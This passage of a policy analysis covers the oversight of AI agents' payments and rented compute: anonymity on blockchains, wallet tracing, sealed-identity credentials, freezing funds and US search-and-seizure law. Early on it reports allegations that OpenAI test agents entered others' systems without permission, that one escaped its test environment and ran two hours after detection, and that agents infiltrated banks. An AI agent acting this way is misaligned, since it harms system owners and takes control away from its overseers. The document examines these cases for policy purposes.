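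California argues in the suit that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems without permission. It also argues that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the whole community. Neither claim depends on a law about AI agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders against the conduct, the return of any profits from it, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

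The total would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, while 17,600 separate actions would cost $44 million. No court has ruled on any of this.

The complaint is about break-ins, but one allegation is also relevant to payments. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an agent that escaped its test environment in September. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until people intervened. The research firm's agent could make about 1,700 payments in that time. A monitoring system that only raises an alarm may therefore be too slow, which is why Davidovic and Tourpe want ways to interrupt an agent before a payment becomes final.

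Arizona's investigation involves banks more directly, but much less is known about it. On November 18 the state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over an "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*, a Reuters story, reports that Mayes would not name the banks or the other companies. According to Infobae, the state also has not disclosed what the agents did inside the banks or whether any customer lost money. Prosecutors had not filed charges when Mayes spoke.

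Reuters reported in October that major American banks were blocking outside agents from making transactions in customers' accounts. Blocking them protects a bank from agents it can recognize, but it also stops customers who want to use an agent from doing so. An agent that logs in with a stolen password may look like the customer, and the bank would then record the victim as the person behind the payment.

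## How anonymity weakens enforcement

If an agent uses a stolen password and the bank mistakes it for the customer, the bank still has a name, though the wrong one. For many blockchain payments, no company has any name for the payer.

AI agents' blockchain payments are usually pseudonymous, not anonymous. A payment is anonymous if nobody can connect it to a known person or to anything else that person did, as when someone drops a banknote in a donation box. A pseudonymous payment comes from a stable account with no name attached. Anyone can see every payment a blockchain wallet has made, so a single payment that reveals the owner links that person to all the others.

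### Missing owners and unnoticed agents

An investigator may not know who owns a wallet or account, may not know that software made the payment, or may know neither.

| | Known to be an agent | Looks like a person |
|---|---|---|
| Owner known | A card payment through Link | An agent that logs in to its owner's bank account |
| Owner unknown | A labeled payment from a self-hosted wallet | An unlabeled payment from a self-hosted wallet |

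If a bank knows who its customer is but not that an AI agent made a payment for them, it may phone the customer, hear that they didn't make the payment, and treat a software fault as theft.

Mao and colleagues note that ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard for agent registries, would let a blockchain program distinguish agents' transactions from people's and apply different rules to each. That would help only with agents that use the standard.

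### Payments with no company in between

FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) counts 259 stablecoins in circulation in mid-2025, worth $316 billion by that October. When one self-hosted wallet (FATF calls these "unhosted") pays another, no exchange or bank takes part, so nobody has to check names or report suspicious payments.

Under the Travel Rule, an exchange that sends a customer's stablecoins to a self-hosted wallet should still record who will receive them. But the stablecoins can then pass through a series of other self-hosted wallets, and the exchange has little chance of knowing who ends up with them.

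Nobody knows how common these direct transfers are. FATF once tried to measure them but could not publish a firm figure because blockchain analytics companies gave it conflicting data. In a July update, FATF (2026) reported that 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated the transfers as high risk, but only 31 of 133 collected and assessed data on them.

Some regulators want companies to check who owns a self-hosted wallet when they transact with it. Singapore expects exchanges to verify that a customer owns the self-hosted wallet receiving the money. Germany licensed one stablecoin issuer on the condition that it verify a self-hosted wallet's owner before redeeming tokens to that wallet.

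An AI agent may rarely need to exchange stablecoins for ordinary money, because it could earn them by selling a service and spend them on data and computing power. FATF found little data on how often people buy things directly with stablecoins, and wants countries to watch for growth in such purchases.

### Tracing a wallet to a person

Investigators usually start by grouping wallets that seem to have one owner. On Bitcoin, a single transaction can spend from several addresses, and the spender normally needs the keys to all of them, so software treats those addresses as having one owner. On Ethereum, the software uses other signs, such as several wallets paying into the same deposit address at an exchange. *AMLBench* (2026) points out that each automated tool does only one narrow task, such as flagging addresses that look criminal. An investigator has to combine several tools to build a case.

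*Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) warns that unusual transactions can make software that groups wallets by likely owner join wallets that belong to different people, and that such errors probably explain some of the largest groups in its results. A regulator who froze every wallet in a group could therefore freeze a stranger's money.

The next step is to trace the money to a company that knows who its customers are, most often an exchange where someone sells the stablecoins. FATF describes an Indian exchange that noticed customers who deposited stablecoins, immediately sold them and withdrew rupees, and did nothing else. Their internet addresses were in Southeast Asia, and several of them used the same device. The exchange eventually reached 21 of them, and Indian officials concluded that workers in scam centers were sending their pay home.

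The ledger alone could not have shown this. The exchange also needed names, phone numbers and device records to compare, and someone to make the calls. The people it found were not running the scams, and FATF's heading for the case describes them as trafficked.

Long chains of wallets make tracing less certain. The ledger records each transfer, but any of them could be a payment to somebody new. Suppose the steps are independent and an investigator is 95 percent sure at each one that the same person still controls the money. That confidence falls to 60 percent after 10 transfers and to 28 percent after 25. FATF lists chains of more than 25 rapid transfers among its warning signs for the financing of terrorism and weapons.

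North Korean hackers who stole about $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 used more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets to launder it. *LOCARD* (2026) traced part of that network by following links backward from one of the hackers' addresses for up to three steps, and calls identifying the whole network an open challenge. Investigators still identified the hackers, as they often do after very large thefts, because many governments and companies work on such cases. They will not give the same attention to an AI agent that cheats a few hundred buyers out of $2 each.

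Some transfers don't appear on the ledger. When two customers of the same exchange pay each other, the exchange usually just changes its own records. Investigators can ask a licensed exchange for those records, but an unlicensed one may never have collected its customers' names.

### What the crime figures measure

The analytics company TRM Labs estimates that criminals and sanctioned organizations received $158 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $64.5 billion in 2024. Its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts this at 1.2 percent of the volume the company could attribute to known services and wallets. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* reports a similar estimate from a rival company, Chainalysis. FATF cites Chainalysis's finding that stablecoins made up 84 percent of its total.

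The two totals are close, but both depend on which wallets the companies have linked to crime. TRM leaves out crimes that began with ordinary money, transfers to wallets it has not identified, and later laundering of the proceeds. Its total does include $72 billion for A7A5, a token tied to the Russian ruble. TRM acknowledges that some of this was general trade by sanctioned Russian businesses rather than sanctions evasion. Much of the increase came from new sanctions and better identification of wallets. Transparency International U.S. (2026) concludes that no single estimate captures the scale precisely.

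None of these figures measures payments by AI agents. TRM's $158 billion total is about 6,000 times the highest estimate of annualized real spending through x402 on Base. An official who cited TRM's total as a reason to regulate agents would be describing a different problem, though agents may come to use the same wallets and tokens.

### Named customers and real users of compute

Compute providers rarely have anonymous customers, because someone has to sign a contract and pay large bills. The usual problem is that someone other than the named customer is using the chips.

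A shell company has a registration and perhaps a bank account, but little or no business of its own. A reseller rents computing power in bulk and rents it out to others. A nominee lends their name as an owner, director or account holder while another person makes the decisions. All three have lawful uses, so finding one is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove wrongdoing.

Suppose a Malaysian data center rents 1,000 H100s to a trading company in Singapore. The company's only director is a local accountant, another firm pays the bills, and the engineers log in from a third country. The data center's records could all be accurate and still not identify who is training a model.

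| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | The company exists and has named directors | Whether the directors make the decisions |
| Ownership declaration | Who held the larger shares on a given date | Smaller owners, private agreements and later changes |
| Payment record | Which account paid | Whose money it was |
| Login record | When and roughly where someone connected | Whom that person works for |
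| Reseller's customer list | The next customer in the chain | Whether that customer is the last |

Ownership rules commonly require a company to name anyone who owns at least about 25 percent of it or controls it in some other way. A company with five equal owners may have nobody who meets that threshold, and the control test depends on the company answering honestly. Few countries check most of what companies declare, and the American register no longer covers American companies.

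Even a perfect ownership record would show only who is entitled to a company's profits, while an AI regulator wants to know who decides what runs on the chips. A front company with an honest owner in a permitted country could therefore pass the headquarters test in the American remote-access rule while serving a restricted company, unless the data center's operator found out.

Licensed exchanges have the same problem. FATF's July update describes offshore exchanges that open accounts at licensed ones by posing as ordinary individuals, then handle far more money than an individual would. Compute providers can also look for a mismatch between who a customer claims to be and how much it spends. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting 1,000 H100s for a year costs about $17.5 million, which a trading company with one director should have trouble explaining, but renting 50 costs less than $900,000, which many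 small companies could plausibly spend.

Anonymity is a smaller obstacle to monitoring very large training runs than to limiting modest amounts of computing power. At the smallest scale, there may be no computing provider that could identify the user. FATF warns that criminals can run openly available models on their own chips, without the safeguards of commercial AI services, and use them to automate fraud, hacking and the movement of stolen funds.

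### Reasons to stay anonymous

People also have good reasons to hide their names from companies and governments. Russia banned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's foundation as extremist in 2021, and Russian courts have convicted people for small donations to it. Bank records helped the authorities find donors. If every payment had to carry a name, any government that could read the records could trace people in the same way.

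Businesses worry about rivals tracking their spending. A rival that learned which wallet belonged to the market research firm in the earlier example could see which data sellers the firm used, how much it spent and when. If an agent pays separately for each answer, its payment record is close to a list of its owner's questions, which is more than most people's card statements reveal.

Criminals can also steal the names that companies collect. Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support staff for customers' names, home addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. The breach affected nearly 70,000 people. People who hold a lot of cryptocurrency have reason to fear robbers who know their balance and address.

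Pseudonyms protect people less than they may expect. *Time Tells All* (2025) describes how an observer can use the timing of internet traffic to link wallets to their users, with few false matches. Skilled criminals know about such methods and can pay for help evading them, but a nervous donor probably doesn't know they exist. Enforcement that depends on unmasking pseudonyms may therefore catch careless and harmless users more easily than dangerous ones.

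The arguments for anonymity are strongest for small payments by private people. They are weak for a company that rents 10,000 chips, because it can give its name to the provider and keep its plans from rivals and the public. Requiring identification only above a certain amount is reasonable, although criminals can split payments and dissidents sometimes need to move large sums.

### Sealing the name until a court asks

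A credential could prove that a responsible person stands behind an agent without naming them to every seller. Cryptographers have known how to build the core of such a system, called a group signature, since 1991. In one version:

1. An issuer, such as a bank, checks the owner's identity and signs a credential.
2. The agent proves to each seller that it has a valid credential, and attaches the owner's name in encrypted form.
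3. The seller checks the proof but can't read the name.
4. If a court orders it, whoever holds the decryption key reveals the name for that one payment.

The closest match to this in FATF's report is a Swiss financial institution's plan for a stablecoin in Swiss francs. The stablecoin's code would reject any transfer to or from a wallet that wasn't on an approved list. Swiss banks, crypto companies or comparably regulated foreign banks would verify the owner of each self-hosted wallet before adding it to the list. Other users would see only the wallet's address. But the address would stay the same from payment to payment, so anyone who matched it to a person could see all the transactions that person had made with it.

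Banks are the obvious issuers of credentials because they already check identities. But many people have no bank account, and banks may turn away anyone who looks troublesome. If several kinds of institution can issue credentials, fewer people lose access, but sellers then depend on the least careful issuer they accept.

Choosing who can unmask users is harder. If one company holds the key that reveals users' identities, one bribed employee could expose everyone. A system can split the key among, say, a bank, a court and a privacy regulator, so that unmasking someone requires any two of them to cooperate. That protects against theft and rogue officials, but not for a dissident whose own country's courts order the unmasking. Moving the key abroad would help the dissident, but it would also help a fraudster in the same country, because there is no cryptographic test for which court orders deserve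 to be obeyed.

Privacy also limits how well monitors can total a customer's payments across companies. If an agent uses a different pseudonym with each company, nobody can tell that 26 small customers are one research firm. If it uses the same pseudonym everywhere, companies can combine their records and may work out who is behind it. A credential can instead contain a fixed daily allowance that covers all of the agent's payments. This enforces a limit without revealing where the money went, but it would not help an investigator recognize a suspicious pattern.

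*StableAML* (2026) mentions a related tool, a "proof of innocence", which lets a holder show that funds came from a lawful source without revealing the transactions behind them. The proof covers only the source of the money, not the person holding it, so a criminal could still spend lawfully obtained money on something harmful.

Someone could also lend or sell their credential. A court order would then identify only a nominee, not the person using the credential, as with a shell company. The credential would discourage lending or selling only if the named person stayed liable for what the agent did until they reported the credential lost or stolen.

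A government could forbid sellers from dealing with agents that have no credential. FATF notes that approved lists may drive people who value privacy out of regulated stablecoins, and some would move to tokens with no controls. A softer rule would let agents without credentials make only small payments. A limit on each wallet would do little, because new wallets cost almost nothing. The operator whom Ling and colleagues found with 337 wallets could have spent $33,700 a day under a daily limit of $100 per wallet. A limit on each seller's total sales to agents without credentials would be harder to get around, but it could also shut out honest buyers once the seller reached it.

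For payments above a modest amount, sealed names seem a better tradeoff than either open names or no names. The case for them is weaker for large compute rentals, because providers have few such customers and the remote-access rule may already require data centers abroad to identify them.

### Acting against someone nobody can name

A court can't fine or imprison a wallet address. Without a name, officials can only make the activity harder to continue.

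Freezing money works well because the companies behind the largest stablecoins can block any address from moving the tokens they issue, whoever owns it. After hackers attacked the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, said it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. Tether says it has frozen over $7 billion in all and returned about $1.2 billion to owners and law enforcement.

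However, an issuer has to decide to act. In September, Democratic investigators in the US Senate accused Tether of leaving wallets alone unless it received a sanctions or seizure notice, even when public evidence tied them to Iran or terrorist groups, according to The Block's *Tether’s USDT at center of Iran’s shadow banking network* (2026). Tether replies that it froze 99 percent of the addresses cited in the report before Chainalysis labeled them Iranian, but that doesn't settle whether it could have acted sooner. The investigators also found that 84 percent of 846 Iran-linked wallets used USDT almost exclusively. Crypto Valley Journal's *US senator seeks probes into Tether over Iran wallets* notes that all of these wallets were already sanctioned or blocked, so the figure can't show how much USDT criminals hold.

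Freezing addresses works better against large thefts than against misbehaving agents. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide, reports that Tether froze $2.24 billion at 4,858 addresses in 12 months, an average of about $461,000 each. By contrast, the wallets in the 337-wallet group started with $40 or $50. Only 3.6 percent of blocked addresses have been released, which could mean that Tether makes few mistakes or that owners find it hard to correct them. Owners who want their money back will usually have to identify themselves, which gives investigators a name but also puts innocent people's privacy at risk.

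*StableAML* notes that criminals also adapt by adding more wallets to the chain. FATF expects freezes to push Iranian organizations toward stablecoins that have no freeze function, such as DAI. After an issuer froze $29 million belonging to a Cambodian conglomerate, the conglomerate launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. Freezing is also less effective when someone locks up a stablecoin on one blockchain and circulates a substitute token on another, because the original issuer may have no control over the substitute.

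Refusing service has a similar record. In 2022, the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) cites an earlier study that found use then fell dramatically. But an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, and the government lifted the sanctions in March 2025. TRM found that money moving between sanctioned organizations and centralized exchanges fell by nearly 30 percent between 2024 and 2025, while those organizations' dealings with decentralized services and services that don't check identities more than tripled. Exchanges kept out many of these customers, who could still use other services.

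A compute provider can suspend an account within a day, before anyone knows who is behind it. Losing service can hurt a large user more than a small one, because few companies can supply 10,000 chips at short notice, while 50 chips are much easier to find elsewhere.

Officials can seize hardware if they know where it is, even if they don't know who is using it. A site with thousands of chips is hard to move, and its owner would not want to lose them. At an assumed $25,000 each, 758 H100s are worth about $19 million. Seizure makes sense when the owner of an undeclared data center is part of the violation. When the user is only a tenant, the chips belong to the provider and may also serve innocent customers, so officials should instead have the account suspended and its data preserved.

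Seizing chips does not recover a model or an agent that somebody has already copied. Mao and colleagues describe how some frameworks, such as OpenClaw, let the language model control its wallet's keys directly. If another copy of the agent has the keys, it can keep spending after officials seize the first machine, unless they also freeze the wallet.

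## When monitoring counts as a search

Officials usually have to demand records from a company to learn who controls a wallet or what a customer is running on rented chips. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits such demands by forbidding unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". A court asks whether anyone conducted a search, whether the government was responsible for it, and whether it was reasonable.

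Police conduct a search when they intrude on private property to gather information, or when they violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. They usually need a warrant to do this. A magistrate can issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must specify what they may search.

### Records that a bank or phone company holds

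The Supreme Court first ruled on mass financial reporting in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). It upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's rule requiring banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, because the reports were limited in scope and related to a legitimate purpose. It did not decide whether the reports violated customers' rights, since none of the customers in the case had claimed to make transactions that large. Two of the six justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting could raise harder constitutional questions.

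In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's checks and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this rule, called the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company.

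The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Phone companies record which cell towers a phone connects to, and police had used those records to place a robbery suspect near the crimes. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, because they revealed far more than a bank statement and people could avoid creating them only by giving up their phones. The Court called its ruling narrow, and some lower courts have been reluctant to extend it to other digital records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

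### The Chatrie decision

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He appeared to be talking on a phone as he approached, so police obtained a warrant for data from Google's Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google first gave police location data without names for 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Police chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, then chose three and received their names, including that of Okello Chatrie.

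On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan replied that protection does not depend on the amount, especially when police can pick any two hours from a complete record. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan answered that people do not give up their privacy by using a phone's ordinary features. She compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs that people store on a company's servers but still regard as their own.

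Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote. He would abandon the test of reasonable expectations, and asked instead whether the data was Chatrie's property. He concluded that it was.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. An appeals court must now consider whether police had probable cause at each step and whether the warrant was specific enough. Even if the warrant was invalid, prosecutors may be able to use the evidence because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have found the last two steps unlawful because the officers chose whom to follow and whom to name without going back to the magistrate. A credential that keeps an agent's owner secret until a court approves identifying that particular owner would avoid this objection.

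Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the ruling has no clear limit. He asked whether police would now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payment log. He thought the third-party doctrine still covers all three, but he pointed out that such records can reveal as much about someone's private life as their location does. No other justice joined that part of the dissent.

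WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* concludes that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law but apply to less and less modern technology. The firm expects courts to protect data more readily when users treat it as their own or when it reveals their personal activities. An agent's payment log may well reveal its owner's personal activities, since it can amount to a list of the owner's questions.

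### Usage totals and customers' data

In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) applied the earlier cases to rented computing power. Cloud companies need to know a customer's name, payment details and chip-hours to run their business, so Lu expects courts to treat these like the dialed numbers in *Smith* and give them little or no protection. Code, models and training data are different because they are the content the customer stores.

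Lu expects courts to protect this content, particularly if the customer encrypts it and keeps the key. Some scholars compare encryption to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagreed in 2001, arguing that encryption is more like writing in a code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing services designed so that even their own staff can't read the customer's data. Requiring them to inspect that data might force them to build a way to read it, which Lu thinks would also raise a free-speech problem.

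Lu wrote before *Chatrie*, which strengthens the case for protecting content and makes that case depend less on encryption. The Court protected Location History even though Google kept it on its servers and could use it for advertising. A customer who stores training data without encryption therefore has a better case than before. Encryption and local storage still matter in practice. Google moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer the kind of warrant used in *Chatrie*.

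Lu's conclusion about usage totals probably holds, because a total reveals very little. If a provider reports that a customer used 12.7 million chip-hours in 53 days, officials can infer a large training run but not what the model is learning. This is a better reason than the one Lu emphasizes, that providers keep these figures for routine business. The phone companies in *Carpenter* also kept their records for routine business, and the Supreme Court still held that obtaining them was a search.

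Software can distinguish training from other work by the current a chip draws. A court might compare this to *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they used a thermal imager to detect heat from a house. However, homes receive more protection than business premises, so the comparison gives a data center only limited support.

Lu also found courts divided on whether customers consent to searches when they accept a company's terms of service. *Chatrie* makes it harder for the government to argue that they do. Alito noted that Google had told users it could share their location with law enforcement, but the majority gave more weight to what Google's prompts left out, such as how precise the records were. A vague clause in a standard cloud contract is therefore weak evidence of consent, though a specific clause that a company's lawyers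 negotiated before it rented 10,000 chips would be much stronger.

Most customers who rent that many chips are companies, which further limits how much *Chatrie* helps them. Companies have Fourth Amendment rights, but the Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that they cannot claim as much privacy as individuals. A record of a company's GPU use is also much less private than a record of a person's visits to doctors and churches.

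### When a provider searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a cloud company can search customers' files for its own reasons without violating it. If the company searches them on the government's behalf, courts may treat it as a government agent. According to Lu, lower courts use several tests to decide this. Some depend on whether officials knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help them. Others depend on whether the government compelled the search, whether the company cooperated with officials, or whether it was performing a public function.

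Most of the cases involve images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report the images they find, but not to look for them. In 2020 an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for known images, because no law required the scan. In another case, it was enough for Facebook to state that it had an independent business purpose.

The same distinction could apply to a compute rule. Lu concludes that the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would not have made providers government agents, because it would have required them to report only the training runs they already knew about, not to search for others. A law that ordered providers to scan customers' code and data for dangerous models probably would make them government agents. Providers monitor usage for performance and security, but Lu found no public sign that they study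 the models their customers train, so they would struggle to show a business reason for scans that began only when the law took effect.

A reporting rule can lead providers to search. The 2024 proposal covered only models that could help with cyberattacks, and a provider can't identify those from chip-hours. A cautious provider might look inside customers' accounts to avoid missing one. A rule with a purely numerical trigger avoids this pressure to search.

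Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed. Two have required a warrant and two have not. The software in those cases matched files to known images, which is a very reliable method. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector is less reliable, with a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. Even a court that trusts image matching might want more evidence than the detector's alarm before letting officials open a customer's code.

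*Chatrie* does not settle these disputes. A warrant ordered Google to search its records, so nobody doubted that the government was responsible for the search. Gorsuch wrote that officials conduct a search when they compel a company to look through a customer's data, but the majority did not discuss companies that search partly for their own reasons.

The same problem could arise with outside auditors. METR reviewed Anthropic by invitation, so it acted as a private party. But if a law required an auditor to go through a company's files and report to the state, a court could treat the auditor as the state's agent. The law would then have to meet the standards for government inspections.

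### Inspecting a data center

A search without a criminal warrant can be reasonable if it enforces a regulation. When an agency demands a company's records, *Morton Salt* requires only that the agency has the authority to ask, that the demand is reasonably specific, and that the information is relevant. The company can challenge the demand in court before complying.

Inspectors who want to enter a building usually need consent or an administrative warrant, which is easier to get than a criminal one. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a case about housing inspections, the Court held that officials could get such a warrant without suspecting a violation in that particular building, as long as they showed that they had chosen it under reasonable general standards. An AI regulator could similarly ask to inspect a random sample of sites above 10 megawatts.

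The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard, where officers found stolen vehicles. It set three conditions for such inspections: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search.

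In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the requirement 5–4 because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before complying. It also held that hotels were not a closely regulated industry, although they needed licenses and had to follow many rules. Until then, only four industries had qualified: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

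Data centers today look more like hotels than gun dealers because, although they follow building, electrical and environmental rules, most host websites and business software that pose no special danger. Congress could make a stronger case for inspecting a narrow group, such as licensed sites with enough chips to train a frontier model, if it explained the risk and clearly limited the inspections.

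Even then, the government would have to show why it couldn't get a warrant. A run that takes 53 days leaves plenty of time to see a judge, and nobody can quickly move 10,000 chips. Someone could delete logs in minutes, but a law could require companies to preserve them while a judge considers the request. Providing for administrative warrants would therefore sacrifice little and make a monitoring law much easier to defend.

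Officials can also collect evidence without going inside. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that regulators did not need a warrant to photograph a chemical plant from the air, so they probably don't need one for satellite images of a data center. It is less clear whether they would need one for power readings. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the city of Naperville, Illinois, searched people's homes when its electric meters recorded their usage every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not looking for crimes. The meters that Kimpson and colleagues propose for detecting training would take 1,800 readings every 15 minutes and would be used to find violations, though they would monitor a business rather than a home.

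### The fight over $200 reports

The most important current test of mass reporting is FinCEN's March 2025 order to money services businesses, such as check cashers and currency exchanges, in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border. It required them to report cash transactions of $200 or more, instead of only those above $10,000, according to Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN’s reporting order for businesses* (2026).

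FinCEN argued that the reports would help investigators find drug cartels' money and learn how cartels use these businesses. It set the threshold at $200 to catch nearly all the payments that a cartel might split to avoid the usual threshold, while leaving out trivial sums. It chose the ZIP codes because they were near the border and already had many reports.

The businesses' trade association, TAMSB (2025), told a Texas court that its members' reports would rise from an average of 9 a week to more than 50,000. Judge Fred Biery of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the reporting order for the businesses that had sued and found that it likely violated the Fourth Amendment (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). He compared the reporting order to "using a blunderbuss to target a fly". He wrote that no cartel would launder millions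 of dollars in $200 steps, and that the order exempted banks and payment apps that compete with the same businesses. He thought investigators could use existing reports to establish probable cause and then get a warrant.

Other courts have not settled the constitutional question. A court in El Paso adopted Biery's reasoning, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a similar injunction in California, but on the ground that FinCEN should have asked for public comments first (McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026)). It expressly declined to decide the Fourth Amendment claim (Papers, Please!'s *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026)).

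FinCEN had meanwhile raised the threshold to $1,000. It renewed the order in September for parts of Texas and New Mexico but dropped California and Arizona, according to the Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had heard the government's appeal in November 2025 but had not ruled.

The government's best precedent is *Shultz*, but the challengers argue that it approved only reports of large transactions. The Institute for Justice, which represents several of the businesses, calculates that $10,000 in 1970 would be about $85,000 today. By that measure, the threshold the Court upheld was about 425 times the $200 threshold. The same argument casts some doubt on the ordinary $10,000 threshold, because inflation has lowered its real value every year without a vote in Congress.

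Critics also question whether the reports are worth the intrusion. Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, told Congress that financial institutions had spent $59 billion on compliance and filed 28.7 million reports, which prompted only 275 investigations. That is about one investigation for every 104,000 reports. The count leaves out cases where investigators used a report after finding a suspect, so it understates the reports' value. But a regulator who wants routine reports on agents' payments will probably have to produce the same kind of figures.

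Anthony also cites a Cato survey in which 83 percent of respondents said the government should need a warrant for financial records. It is unclear how much such surveys matter in court. Gorsuch complained in *Chatrie* that nobody knows whether a "reasonable" expectation is one that people actually have or one that judges think they should have.

### Five demands

The same tests give different answers for different kinds of monitoring.

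| Demand | Is it a search? | What officials would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own FLOP total | Perhaps, but a very limited one | A clear reporting rule |
| A cloud customer's chip-hours | Probably not | A reporting rule or a subpoena to the provider |
| Training data | Very likely | A warrant, or real consent |
| One agent's payment history | Probably not under *Miller*, but less certain since *Chatrie* | A subpoena for the payments and a warrant for the agent's instructions |
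| Every agent payment in a period | Unsettled | A narrow law with a threshold and limits on use |

The third-party doctrine doesn't apply when the government asks a developer for its own FLOP total, because the developer hasn't given the figure to anyone else. *Shultz* and *Morton Salt* are the better precedents. A request for a single number that bears directly on the law's purpose is about as limited as a demand can be, and a court would very likely find it reasonable.

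A provider required to report a customer's chip-hours might object to the burden, as the border businesses did. Its objection would be weak if the rule covered only very large customers, since it might then file only a few reports a year. A rule that required a report on everyone who rented a single GPU would look more like the $200 order.

Training data is the hardest for officials to get. A criminal warrant requires evidence of a crime, and failing to file a report may not be a crime. An administrative warrant could cover a regulatory violation, but the judge would still have to limit what inspectors could read. Officials might do better to ask the developer for a description of the data and seek the data itself only if the description looked false.

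Officials can read an agent's transfers on a public blockchain without conducting a search. The wallet company's records of the owner's name and payments resemble the bank records in *Miller*. In June 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge from James Harper, a Coinbase customer whose records the tax authority had obtained (ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to IRS summons* (2025)). The refusal set no precedent and came a year before *Chatrie*, so a later customer could try again. The owner's instructions to the agent are much more like emails, and an investigator would probably need a warrant to read them.

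A demand for records of every agent payment would cover people whom nobody suspects of anything. The closest comparison may be a "tower dump", in which police request records of every phone that connected to a cell tower during a certain period. A tower dump reveals little about each person but covers many people. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts have split on whether it is a search, and *Chatrie* did not address the question. The government could cite *Shultz* to argue that mass reporting is sometimes lawful. But Biery blocked an order with a $200 threshold, and reporting every $2.50 purchase would cover amounts 80 times smaller.

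A narrower rule would have a better chance of being upheld. It could require daily summaries only for customers whose agents spend more than $10,000, or it could give officials payment records without names and require them to ask a court for each name.

All these answers assume that the person affected has Fourth Amendment rights. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Court held that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would therefore have little chance of using the amendment to resist an American demand for its records. An American cloud company that received the demand could still raise its own rights.

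### How European law differs

European courts have no third-party doctrine, so people keep their privacy rights when they give information to a bank. In *M.N. and Others v. San Marino* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that those rights cover bank records. When judging a demand for records, a court asks whether a clear law authorizes it, whether the demand serves a legitimate aim, and whether it goes further than necessary. To decide the last question, known as proportionality, the court considers how many people the measure affects, how long the data is kept and who can see it.

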